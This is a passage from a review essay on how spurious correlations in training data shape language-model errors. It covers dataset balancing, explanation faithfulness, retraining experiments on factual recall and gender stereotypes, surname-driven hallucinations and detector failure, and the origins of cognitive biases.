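Here β is the accuracy one would expect on the new test from an ordinary ImageNet model that did equally well on the old one. Higher accuracy on the new test therefore doesn't count if it is only what the model's accuracy on the old test would predict.

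Fang and colleagues recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with captions and another on the same photographs with class labels. The model trained with captions was no more robust. They then trained a model on only the images from a varied Flickr collection, adding class labels at the end by searching the captions for words such as "church". This model was almost as robust as one trained on the same collection with CLIP's method. Changing the prompts or the training method also made little difference. They conclude that CLIP owes its robustness almost entirely to the variety of its training images.

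Fang and colleagues also rule out the number of images as the cause, citing earlier research in which training on a random sample of a dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. This complicates the popular idea that scale solves the problem. More data from the same source contains more counterexamples, which should help a model of the kind Tu and colleagues studied, but their proportion stays the same. On Fang and colleagues' measure, the gain comes from finding different sources.

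Their evidence bears only indirectly on spurious correlations. The test sets contain drawings, unusual viewpoints and photographs from new collections, and most don't reverse a known correlation. ObjectNet comes closest, because its photographers placed household objects against random backgrounds.

Bommasani and colleagues also cautiously favor this view, writing that varied pretraining data may protect a model from a correlation that holds in only part of the data. But they list the correlation between cows and grass among the problems that foundation models probably leave unsolved, and note that pretraining can introduce a bias that the fine-tuning data didn't have. Variety can help only if the correlation fails somewhere in the corpus. If nearly all the kidney papers from 1999 to 2021 used the racial adjustment, adding more papers from those years would add few counterexamples.

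### No natural corpus can be balanced

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in tasks that test language understanding, any correlation between a single word and the correct answer is spurious. "Amazing" often appears in favorable film reviews, but it also appears in sarcastic ones and in sentences such as "The trailer was amazing, unlike the film," so a competent reader doesn't judge a review by that word alone. On their account, a curator who wanted to even out every suspicious pattern would have to balance every word across the possible answers.

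They make this precise for tasks with two possible answers. Let xᵢ be 1 if word i appears in a text and 0 otherwise, and let y be the label, such as 1 for a favorable review and 0 for an unfavorable one. A task is a competency problem if

p(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 0.5 for every word i.

No word on its own then gives any information about the label, so a model can succeed only by combining words.

This standard is much stricter than requiring a correlation to hold in new data. The word "amazing" will probably predict praise in next year's reviews, and Gardner and colleagues accept that someone who only wants an accurate classifier should use it. They object to relying on it when researchers want to know whether a machine understands how people express opinions, because a high score may reflect word counts instead.

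#### Why human choices leave a trace

Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of how people produce data to argue that real datasets will fail this standard. In one example, a person collects reviews from a balanced supply that contain "amazing", 100 favorable and 100 unfavorable. The collector finds the word odd in an unfavorable review and rejects such reviews with probability r. If r is 0.2, about 80 unfavorable reviews remain with the 100 favorable ones, so the favorable share is 100/180, or 55.6%. In general, this share is 1/(2 − r). The rejections represent the effects of habits of phrasing, social prejudice, and the wording of the instructions that crowd workers receive. Gardner and colleagues don't claim that people consciously work this way.

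Collecting more reviews in the same way leaves the share at 55.6%, but it makes the bias easier to detect. The test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ is the share without bias (here 0.5), and n is the number of times the word appears. Gardner and colleagues set a 1% significance level and divide it by the number of words they test, about 28,000, so that chance alone rarely produces a finding. With that correction, z must exceed roughly 5. They call a word that passes this threshold an artifact. The figures below apply the test to the invented reviews.

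| Appearances of the word | z for a 55.6% share | Smallest share that counts as an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | about 75% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | about 58% |
| 10,000 | 11.1 | about 52.5% |

Larger datasets contain more detectable artifacts even if people's habits stay the same. A model that learns from 10,000 examples can estimate a weak pattern more reliably than one that learns from 100, and may start to use it, even if the bias itself is no stronger.

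Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, another large collection of sentence pairs, in which each pair is labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier researchers had noticed extreme cases such as "nobody", which appears almost only in contradictions. The test also flagged very common words that are only slightly associated with a label, including "for", "to" and "near". To see whether such words affect a model, the team replaced one sentence with a single word and left the other blank. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it to the 50 least associated. The model gave the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when shown the strongly associated words. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that these inputs don't resemble ordinary text, so the experiment may misjudge how much the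 words matter there.

They also worked out how an editor could remove the artifacts. Suppose 55.6% of the reviews containing "amazing" are favorable, and an editor reverses the verdict of every review but keeps the word. Now 55.6% of those reviews are unfavorable, so the bias is just as large in the other direction. If she instead reverses the verdict in half of the reviews, chosen regardless of their wording, the share becomes 50%. Two existing collections of edited texts fit this reasoning. In a set of yes-or-no questions, editors had changed the answer a little less than half the time for the typical word, and almost all the artifacts were gone. In a set of film reviews, editors had reversed every verdict, and the edited reviews had as many artifacts as the originals.

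#### Negation, and why balancing can go too far

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) extend this argument in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* and use it against balancing itself. A variant of their toy example needs only four film reviews.

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| good | + |
| bad | − |
| not good | − |
| not bad | + |

In a set of four reviews, "good", "bad" and "not" each appear once in a favorable review and once in an unfavorable one, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard perfectly. But the pair "not good" still predicts the label every time, and a model can get all four reviews right by memorizing them, without learning how "not" changes meaning.

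A model that memorizes word pairs fails on new text. In Schwartz and Stanovsky's example, the training set contains "very good" as a favorable review. A model that has memorized this phrase will misread "not very good", which contains it. If a single word counts as spurious because context can reverse its meaning, a pair of words should too.

The curator might therefore balance the pairs so that "not good" is favorable as often as unfavorable. She would have to add a copy of "not good" with the label +, and a copy of each of the other three reviews with the opposite label. Every review would then appear once with each label. This would remove the shortcut, but it would also remove the meaning of negation, and a model could learn nothing from the reviews.

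The curator could try to keep negation learnable by adding longer reviews. If "yeah, right" marks sarcasm, then "good, yeah right" is unfavorable and "not good, yeah right" is favorable. Adding the two matching reviews with "bad" balances every pair, while the full combination still determines the label. But a model could memorize combinations of three as easily as pairs, so the curator would have to balance those too. Schwartz and Stanovsky state the general result that if the longest text in a dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words leaves nothing to learn. They leave open whether some middle level removes all the shortcuts but keeps the meaning, and whether anyone could find it.

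Even if such a level exists, they doubt that anyone should want it. Most sentences leave out much of what the reader needs to know, and people fill the gaps with what is usually true. When asked who the president of the United States is, a sensible speaker names the current one, unless the conversation is about 2019 or the first season of *The West Wing*. It is also worth knowing that "people are happy when they receive a gift", even though someone might be unhappy to receive one. A fully balanced dataset would prevent a model from learning such defaults.

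Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social biases, where they see good reason to keep a model from learning a default. The assumption that a Black patient has better kidneys is presumably one of these biases. They still expect balancing the data to be only a partial remedy for them.

In adversarial filtering, dataset builders remove the questions that an existing model finds easy, hoping to keep only those that require understanding. Schwartz and Stanovsky report that stronger models then find subtler patterns in the remaining questions, and that models essentially solved most such datasets within a year or two. On HellaSWAG, a test of common sense built this way, scores rose from 47% to 93%. Scores may also have risen because the newer models understood more, and the figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

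#### What to do instead

Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend teaching a model when a default assumption fails. A developer could add more text with negation, sarcasm, humor and metaphor to both the task examples and the pretraining corpus. The model would still treat "amazing" as favorable by default, but it would also learn what "not amazing" means.

They would also let models decline to answer or ask for more information. They gave a sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased. The model classified it as favorable with 99.99% confidence. Three attribution methods each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. A model that must always choose a label does no worse by guessing from such words.

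Schwartz and Stanovsky's last proposal is to rely less on large-scale fine-tuning. A pretrained model that needs a few dozen examples, or none, has less chance to pick up the habits of the people who wrote the examples. This helps only with correlations in the task data, and they acknowledge that a model may already have learned others in pretraining.

The main objection to this argument is that balancing can be useful without being perfect. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept this, saying that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and help models generalize, and that filtered datasets cost less to train on. For example, Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that an earlier project had selected because its examples were ambiguous to a model. Training on this subset had given better results on new data than training on the full set, and the subset had far fewer artifacts than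 a random sample of the same size. A curator who wants to break the link between race and kidney estimates doesn't need to make every word in the corpus neutral.

The formal argument also concerns labeled datasets. In a pretraining corpus, the "label" is the next word, so perfect balance would mean that no word made any other word more likely to come next. No human text is like that, and a language model could learn nothing from text that was. A natural corpus therefore can't be balanced in this sense, but the definition also counts a lot of ordinary knowledge as spurious.

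### Explanation is a separate fault

Curating, diversifying and balancing training data all affect what a model learns about subjects such as cows or kidneys. But a self-explanation is also about how the model reached its answer, and text that people wrote before the model existed can't describe that process.

A model can learn to explain its answers from human examples, each with an input x, an answer y, and an explanation e that a person wrote. Training reduces −log p(e | x, y), the loss for predicting that explanation. Two models might both answer "cow", one because of the animal's shape and the other because of the grass. If both give the same probability to the explanation "It has horns and no hump", they have the same loss. The loss has no term for how a model reached its answer, so it doesn't favor the model for which the explanation is accurate.

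Clean data would not by itself make a model's explanations faithful. Suppose half the cows in the training pictures stand on sand, and the model learns to recognize cows by the outline of their backs, which is a good method. People who explain how they recognized a cow usually mention horns, so the model learns to mention them too. Its answer is right and doesn't rest on a spurious correlation, and the cow does have horns, but the explanation is unfaithful because the model used the outline of the back.

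Post-training could make a model's explanations more or less faithful. A developer who rewards the explanations that human raters prefer is rewarding accurate facts and clear writing, because raters can judge those but can't see what the answer depended on. A developer could instead change the input, check whether the answer changes, and reward explanations that correctly predicted the result. Faithfulness would then depend on what the developer chose to reward, and the pretraining corpus might matter little.

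As early as 2021, Bommasani and colleagues had doubts about training a model to explain its own answers. They pointed out that language models are very good at producing fluent, plausible text with no grounding in truth, and that their explanations might be equally ungrounded. They were also wary of methods that explain a model from outside, such as attribution maps, because these can be unfaithful too.

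They add that a faithful explanation of one answer may be of little help in understanding the next. A foundation model may handle all its tasks with a few shared mechanisms, or it may use many separate, specialized ones. GPT-3's accuracy at judging film reviews, for instance, varied even between prompts with nearly the same meaning. If different wordings trigger different mechanisms, an explanation that is accurate for one question could be wrong for a close paraphrase.

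Bommasani and colleagues think a deeper understanding requires studying the model's mechanisms. For example, if a model solves a word problem and writes that it added two numbers, a researcher who had already identified how the model does addition could check whether that mechanism was active while the model solved the problem. If it wasn't, the written step would be suspect even if the sum was right.

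Bommasani and colleagues did not test these reasons for doubt, and their paper predates chatbots that reason at length before answering. Someone who blames the corpus could fairly object that human explanations are training data too, so a fault in how models learn to explain is still a fault in the data. Filtering would still not fix it, because a filter that removes false statements would keep "It has horns and no hump", which is true.

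### Where the views disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different meanings of "spurious". Gardner and colleagues call a correlation spurious if it rests on a single word, even if it holds almost everywhere. Someone who wants a safe medical chatbot cares whether acting on the correlation leads to bad advice. The correlation for "amazing" is spurious only by the first standard, but the racial adjustment is spurious by both. A person can therefore accept that every corpus contains single-word correlations and still want to remove the harmful ones.

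Other disagreements are factual, and experiments can help settle them. The works above rarely state their views as predictions, but the views suggest different experimental results.

| If this view is right | Removing one correlation from the corpus | A larger model and corpus | Self-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus is at fault | The error disappears from every product built on the model | The error remains if the new text has the same skew | False reasons become rarer as false text does |
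| Varied data weaken correlations | It helps, but adding enough counterexamples works too | Worst-group accuracy rises where the new data contain counterexamples | No direct prediction |
| No natural corpus can be balanced | The model relies on subtler correlations instead | The model can exploit weaker correlations | No direct prediction |
| Explanation is a separate fault | Answers improve, but unfaithful reasons can remain | Reasons sound more plausible without becoming more faithful | Faithfulness depends on how developers train the model to explain |

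The views conflict most over scale. Larger and broader corpora should raise accuracy on cases that contradict a correlation if varied data are enough. But if stronger models keep finding subtler patterns, accuracy may rise on existing tests and drop on each new one. To tell which prediction is right, researchers need tests that reverse a correlation nobody had thought to filter out.

A curator who already suspects certain correlations, such as those involving race in medical text, can search for them in advance. Gardner and colleagues' test doesn't require prior suspicions, but it checks only one word at a time. Their 28,000 words form about 392 million pairs and 3.7 trillion combinations of three, and the toy reviews show that pairs can contain a misleading pattern even when each word looks harmless on its own. If most of the important correlations appear only in combinations of words, curators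 will usually learn about them from a model's mistakes.

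## Whether the training data cause the errors

The old kidney equations are a likely source of the chatbots' race-based answers, but the studies of those answers didn't test this by changing the training data. Other researchers have changed training data to test its effect on factual recall, gender stereotypes and other behavior.

### Counting and intervening

Suppose a researcher counts the documents in a corpus that mention both a country and its capital. She finds that a language model can name the capitals of countries with high counts, such as France, but often fails on countries with low counts. The counts can predict the model's success even if it learned the capitals from other documents, because the corpus contains more of everything about famous countries. For France, that includes pages about Paris that never mention the country and stories about French presidents at work.

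Researchers can separate these causes by removing from the corpus only the documents that mention France and Paris together, then training a second model in the same way as the first. If only the second model fails to name the capital, removing those documents caused the failure.

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal effect as a measurable change in a model's behavior after a controlled change to its data. An experiment can therefore show that some text contributes to an error even if other causes exist and removing the text only reduces the error.

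The main obstacle is that each comparison needs another training run, which is expensive. In an earlier experiment that Nadkarni and colleagues describe, a team deleted every document that linked the terms in a set of factual questions, 30% of the corpus, and then trained a new model from scratch. Deleting that much text also unintentionally changes how often other words appear and which subjects the corpus covers, and either change could affect the answers.

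### Rewriting a stretch of training

Nadkarni and colleagues avoid most of the cost by repeating only a short stretch of training. They used OLMo 2, an open family of language models, in versions with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Its developers published the training text in its original order, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Call two successive checkpoints M₁ and M₂, and the text between them D. The experiment then has three stages:

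1. **Select test items.** The researchers chose facts that the model got wrong at M₁ and right at M₂. To exclude lucky guesses, they required the model to keep answering correctly until a much later checkpoint.
2. **Match documents.** They searched D for documents that mentioned both halves of a chosen fact, such as "France" and "Paris".
3. **Alter and retrain.** They replaced those documents with unrelated ones, nearly always of exactly the same length. Then they restarted training from M₁ and ran it over the altered text, which gave a new checkpoint, M₂*.

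The estimated effect of the removed documents is the accuracy of M₂ on the chosen facts minus the accuracy of M₂*. Repeating a stretch of training on identical text gave slightly different results because of how the work was spread over many processors, so the team ran the original and altered versions five times each and compared the averages.

The facts came from ParaRel, a collection of statements such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". The model received each statement without its last part and ranked a list of possible endings by probability. The team targeted 62 to 367 facts and replaced 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents, depending on the model and the stretch of training.

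Accuracy on these facts fell in every case, while accuracy on all the other ParaRel facts barely changed. The removed documents therefore contributed specifically to learning the targeted facts. The team also tested replacing the removed documents with ones about the same kind of relation between other things, such as other countries and their capitals. The effect was similar, so the model had lost the specific pair of names.

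The researchers also did the reverse, moving documents with co-occurrences from the next stretch of training into D. This made the model learn some facts earlier, though it never got all of them right.

### What the unexplained remainder means

Removing the co-occurrences left most of the learning intact. The models' accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above that of a majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer for a type of fact. For statements about which language a person spoke, for instance, the baseline names the same language every time.

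In a more drastic version, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned even one half of a fact. Accuracy then fell to the baseline. This experiment was much less targeted, since it replaced between 17.3% and 43.7% of the documents, but it suggests that the rest of the learning also came from documents about the same subjects.

Some of the remainder could come from co-occurrences earlier in training, which the team left in place. These can't be enough on their own, because the learning stopped when the team removed every mention, even though the earlier co-occurrences were still there. But a model might combine an earlier sentence about France and Paris with a later one that mentions only Paris. It might also connect facts across documents, such as one that says the Louvre is in Paris and another that says it is in France. Nadkarni and colleagues also mention names that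 the model represents in similar ways. A search for exact names also misses text that expresses a fact in other words.

The search also finds many documents that don't contain the fact. For example, a page may mention Paris and France without including the fact that Paris is the capital. The team used GPT-5 to judge a sample of the documents with a co-occurrence. It rated most as being on a related topic, but only some as containing enough information to answer the question.

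A curator who deletes every document in which two terms appear together may therefore leave much of the association in the model. Co-occurrence counts capture only part of what the model learned from the data, so the remaining association isn't evidence that the model learned it from something else.

Many questions don't contain a pair of names, so the team also tested three sets of multiple-choice exam questions. For each question, they used BM25, a standard keyword search, to find 1,000 relevant documents in the stretch of training text. The figures below are for questions the model had just learned to answer.

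| Test | Model | Accuracy with original text | Accuracy after removal | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 26.9% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 26.9% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 27.6% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 27.6% |
| SciQ (science) | 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| SciQ (science) | 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 25.0% |

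Removing the documents lowered accuracy every time, by 13 to 42 points, but accuracy never reached the baseline. Removing the documents found by a more sophisticated search method, which compares the meanings of texts, had a smaller effect.

### Pronouns and professions

The experiments on facts show how a model learns something true, but Nadkarni and colleagues also applied their method to an error that looks much more like a spurious correlation. They used WinoBias, a set of 783 pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun's gender, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he". The model must decide which person the pronoun refers to. The pronoun's gender doesn't indicate which person is meant, but a model that associates developers with men may choose the designer when it reads "she".

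The team selected the pairs that a checkpoint got right when the pronoun matched the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. Then they searched the stretch of training text before that checkpoint for every document that mentioned one of the professions in those pairs. For professions with a male stereotype, they changed the male pronouns in those documents to female ones, and for professions with a female stereotype they did the opposite. They changed the pronouns regardless of whom they referred to, so a page about a developer and his mother would have ended up with female pronouns for both.

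After retraining, the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences shrank in both models and for both kinds of profession. The edits affected 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents in the training data but less than 1% of the words and word fragments. The team changed the skew they suspected of causing a specific error, and the error became less common, which is stronger evidence that skewed text causes errors than any count could provide.

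This evidence is still limited, because each test used only 18 to 91 sentence pairs and the edits fell within the first 6,000 training steps. Completing the training would expose the model to far more text with the original skew, which might restore the stereotype. Nadkarni and colleagues acknowledge that such local changes limit what they can conclude about fully trained models, and note that a developer with more computing power could apply the same method to a whole training run.

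### True data and unsupported answers

Researchers can also control the data by inventing them. The experiments in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* used 20,000 imaginary people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes, such as a birth city, a university and an employer. This let the researchers set exactly how strongly a surname predicted an attribute while keeping everything else the same.

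They modeled this on real patterns, such as the link between surnames ending in "kov" and Russian birthplaces. Each surname had an assigned value for an attribute, such as a particular city. With probability ρ, a person with that surname received the assigned value, and otherwise the value came at random from all the possibilities. If there are k possible values, then

P(assigned value | surname) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

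With 100 cities and ρ = 0, the surname does not help predict the city, and the probability is 1%. With ρ = 0.9, it is 90.1%. Each biography in the training text correctly described its imaginary subject at every value of ρ, so any effect had to come from a skew in accurate data.

The researchers generated 50 short biographies for each of 10,000 people and trained small language models on them from scratch. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about 5,000 of these people, and to answer "I don't know" about people who were not in the biographies. Training models to say "I don't know" is a common defense against hallucinations, which are confident statements without a basis in fact. The main comparison used models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

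#### Recall and refusal

As ρ rose, the models answered fewer questions correctly about people they had read about, and they said "I don't know" less often when asked about people they had not read about. When they did answer questions about the second group, they increasingly gave the value assigned to the person's surname. The larger models in the experiment had both problems too.

Recall fell even though a model could get the right city nine times in ten by guessing from the surname. In a medium-sized model, nearly all the lost accuracy came from answering "I don't know" about people whose biographies were in its training data. The model almost never gave a wrong answer about these people.

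The likely reason is that the correlation makes remembering harder to distinguish from guessing. When ρ is 0, a model can produce someone's birth city only if it has memorized that person's biography. When ρ is 0.9, it can produce a plausible city for anyone with a familiar surname, so how easily it produces an answer no longer indicates whether the person was in the training data. A model trained to refuse questions about strangers will then also refuse some questions about people who were in its training data.

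The researchers found a similar effect for the wording of questions. When they made a particular question format correlate with a particular attribute during fine-tuning, the model gave fewer correct answers about known people and fewer refusals about unknown people. A correlation can therefore disrupt refusal training even if it doesn't involve names.

#### Error detectors

Developers also use separate methods to catch hallucinations after a model has produced them. Some look at the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer. One of these is perplexity:

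perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words or word fragments in the answer, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th one. If each one had a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would be about 1.1, and at 0.1 it would be 10. A high value suggests high model uncertainty. Another method, linear probing, trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish supported answers from unsupported ones.

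To test these detectors, the researchers asked the models where 2,000 known people were born, and asked the same about strangers created by changing those people's middle names. The detectors had to tell the two groups apart. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but most did poorly when it was 0.9. The results were similar when the researchers added the biographies to the training of SmolLM2-1.7B, a language model that had already learned from ordinary text.

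The researchers counted any answer about a stranger as a hallucination, because the person did not exist. If the strangers had come from a larger population that followed the same rule, guesses from the surname would have been right about 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9. So the detectors failed to find unsupported answers, which is somewhat different from failing to find wrong ones. The danger is greatest for the remaining 10% of people, about whom the model gives a confident but false answer.

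#### A check on real models

Nobody can set ρ for a finished commercial model, so the researchers looked for a substitute. They put questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. They asked each question ten times and took the most common answer. Then they measured how strongly that answer went with the subject of the question in Wikipedia, using the Jaccard similarity:

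J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention at least one)

If 200 articles mention the subject, 100 mention the answer and 50 mention both, J is 50/250, or 0.2.

When J was higher, the models rated themselves as more confident and gave the same answer more consistently, even when it was wrong. The researchers could take only these two measurements on GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, because they could reach those models only through the developers' online services. They could also run the detectors on the two smaller models, and most of the detectors were barely better than chance on the fifth of the data with the highest J.

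One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The phrase "computer scientist" has a similarity of 0.0785 with the association and only 0.0099 with the academy, so the model plausibly based its answer on her profession.

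However, this part of the study is observational and has the same weakness as counting documents about France. Wikipedia is a stand-in for the models' training data, and a high J may be correlated with famous subjects, common answers or particular types of question. The surname experiment shows that a correlation can cause a model to give confident answers without support. The SimpleQA results fit that explanation but don't establish it for GPT-5.

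### Why a good learner uses the correlation

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* also gives a mathematical reason why detectors that rely on confidence should fail. In its setup, a learner must predict a label, +1 or −1, for points spread evenly over a sphere. In one part of the sphere the label is +1 for 99% of the points, and in another it is −1 for 99%. Together these parts cover a fraction of about ρ of the sphere. Elsewhere the labels are random, so a learner can get them right only by memorizing each point. The first two parts correspond to people in the surname experiment whose surnames predict their birthplace, and the rest of the sphere corresponds to people whose surnames don't.

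The average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the +1 part, −0.98 in the −1 part, and 0 where the labels are random. The sign of the learner's output f(x) gives the predicted label, and |f(x)| serves as the learner's confidence. A detector flags a prediction as a hallucination if |f(x)| is below some threshold τ. It works if |f(x)| is large for points in the training set and small for other points.

The proof concerns kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label mainly from the labels of similar points. Its behavior depends on how closely it fits the training set and how widely it generalizes.

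| Learner | Memorized point with a random label | New point where labels are predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Smooths over individual labels | Output near 0, so the detector wrongly flags it | Output near ±0.98, so the detector misses it |
| Treats only almost identical points as similar | Output near the true label | Output 0, so the detector flags it |
| Fits every training point and still predicts new ones well | Output equal to the true label | Output near ±0.98, so the detector misses it |

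The second learner is the only one that the detector can monitor properly, but it is useless for predicting anything new. The main theorem concerns the third learner, which most resembles a language model that has memorized many facts and can also generalize. Under this theorem, as the training set grows, the learner's average confidence about a new point in the predictable parts approaches at least 0.98, except with a small probability. Any threshold below 0.98 will let such predictions through. Where the labels are random, the learner's output for new points tends to 0, so the detector still works there.

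The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The learner's measure of similarity depends only on the difference between two points and changes smoothly.
- The functions it can learn have a certain degree of smoothness, and the true pattern is one of them. To allow for this, the proof leaves narrow gaps at the borders between the parts.
- The training points are distinct enough for the equations to have a unique solution.
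- Either the number of dimensions grows along with the training set in a particular way, or the measure of similarity has a narrow spike that lets the learner memorize single points without disturbing its other predictions.

Very wide neural networks behave like kernel regression under certain conditions, so the researchers extend the theorem to language models. This extension is much less certain than the theorem itself, because real models have limited width and learn sequences of words instead of two labels. In a small experiment with ordinary neural networks, detection did get worse as the predictable part grew.

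The theorem is also less paradoxical than it may sound, because a confidence of 0.98 is justified as long as new points come from the same source as the old ones. In the predictable parts, 99% of such points have the expected label. As in the example of cows and grass, the confidence is misplaced for the other 1%, and for many more points if the model is used on a population in which the pattern doesn't hold.

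### Pretraining or post-training

A chatbot goes through at least two kinds of training, and either could introduce an error. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of the two on cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. For example, a person may prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two rates mean the same thing. Language models show many such biases, but some may not come from spurious correlations.

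Itzhak and colleagues used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The developers of each had turned it into an assistant by training it on a different set of instructions and example answers. OLMo's set, Tulu-2, consists of conversations, and T5's set, Flan, covers over 1,000 language tasks. The researchers trained each model on both sets separately, three times per set with different random settings, which gave 12 models.

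They tested each one for 32 biases, mostly with pairs of questions about business decisions. In a test for anchoring, for instance, one version asked what share of a resource to allocate to a project. The other first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. The basic score is

score = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂),

where a₁ is the answer to the neutral question, a₂ is the answer to the other one, and k is 1 or −1 so that a positive score means a humanlike bias. If a model chose 50% without the anchor and 70% with it, the score would be 20/70, or about 0.29.

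One of the biases was belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one version of the belief bias test, the average scores show the pattern the researchers were looking for.

| | Tulu-2 instructions | Flan instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Changing the instructions made little difference here, while changing the pretrained model reversed the direction. Itzhak and colleagues tested whether this held across all 32 biases by treating each model's scores as coordinates and measuring how well the 12 models formed groups. They used the silhouette score, which is near 1 if every model is much closer to its own group than to the other, and near 0 if the groups overlap. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014.

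The pretrained model therefore explained the biases better than the instruction data did, but 0.104 is a low score. Models in different groups were on average only 12% farther apart than models in the same group. When the researchers used the results of individual scenarios instead of one score per bias, grouping by instruction data also scored significantly better than chance (0.034, against 0.066 for the pretrained model). Six more models, which other teams had built from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, also clustered mainly by pretrained model.

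#### What remains for post-training

Before instruction training, the two models showed little bias. On tests of belief bias with invalid arguments, OLMo scored 0.00 in its pretrained form and 0.53 in its developers' finished version. T5's score rose from 0.03 to 0.39. Itzhak and colleagues interpret this as a latent bias that a model acquires in pretraining but that appears in its answers only later. But they can't observe the latent bias directly. It could also be that post-training creates much of the measurable bias, while pretraining influences its direction.

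Chance also affected the results. In three training runs that differed only in their random settings, T5 with Flan instructions scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favoring members of its own group. An auditor who tested only one of these models could have reported either no bias or a very strong one.

The experiment may also understate the influence of post-training. To save money, the team used about 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Their versions of T5 averaged 0.10 on the test of belief bias with valid arguments, while the version its developers trained in full scored 0.50. However, the Llama and Mistral models had been through full post-training, and their results led to the same conclusion.

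This evidence doesn't isolate the pretraining corpus as the cause. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as data, so swapping one for the other changes all three. Itzhak and colleagues say that training the same model on different corpora would be one way to isolate the effect of pretraining, but they consider it too costly. Their results suggest that developers should look for the origin of a bias in the stages before post-training, but don't show that the training text causes it.

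### When sentence structure predicts the subject

Fine-tuning data can introduce correlations of their own. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied the correlation between a question's grammatical form and its subject, which a curator could easily overlook. A model that has often seen questions like "Where is Paris located?" might learn to answer questions of this form with a country. In one of their examples, a model still answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

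The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 statements about places, people, organizations and creative works. They gave each type of fact its own template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech such as verb, adverb, verb. The wording was deliberately vague, along the lines of "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", so that only the form of the sentence indicated the type of fact. Then they tested the models with the usual template for a fact and with a template from another subject. These are the results for the largest model:

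| Wording of the prompt | Accuracy with the usual template | Accuracy with another subject's template |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The drop from 94% to 40% shows that the models depended on a feature that does not justify the answer. In the antonym row, the model gave the trained answer almost as often when the prompt expressed the opposite relation, so its answers depended very little on what the sentence meant.

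Grammar can't be the whole explanation, though. With random words in the same sequence of parts of speech, accuracy fell to 13%. If the models had relied on that sequence alone, accuracy should have stayed high. They may have used the sentence's form together with familiar or at least sensible wording.

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same dependence in models they had not trained. They used tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions with fixed templates. For the task of classifying social media posts as positive or negative, they replaced words in the templates with synonyms. OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on the usual templates and 48% on others, and GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both.

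These figures are harder to interpret. Shaib and colleagues didn't know which templates each model had seen with which examples, so they counted a template as usual if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and as foreign if it answered incorrectly. A model tends to do better on slight variations of questions it got right than on variations of questions it got wrong, whatever the reason for its mistakes, so some of the drop comes from how the templates were sorted. Of these models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on the tasks, and the researchers call their conclusions about GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They didn't test models trained to reason at length before answering.

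### Answers without reasons

These experiments measured models' answers, not their explanations. Nadkarni and colleagues ranked possible answers by probability, and Itzhak and colleagues scored choices. The surname experiment and the tests by Shaib and colleagues compared short answers with the expected ones. Together, the experiments provide good evidence that training data can cause errors in a model's answers, but no direct evidence about the reasons it would give.

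The surname experiment would suit such a test because its designers know what information the model had. Suppose a model trained with ρ = 0.9 states that someone named Petkov, who does not appear in the training text, was born in Moscow, and a researcher asks why. Only the surname predicts the city, so an explanation that cites the surname would probably be faithful, while one that cites a childhood in Moscow would be made up.

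## Whether larger models and larger datasets remove the correlations

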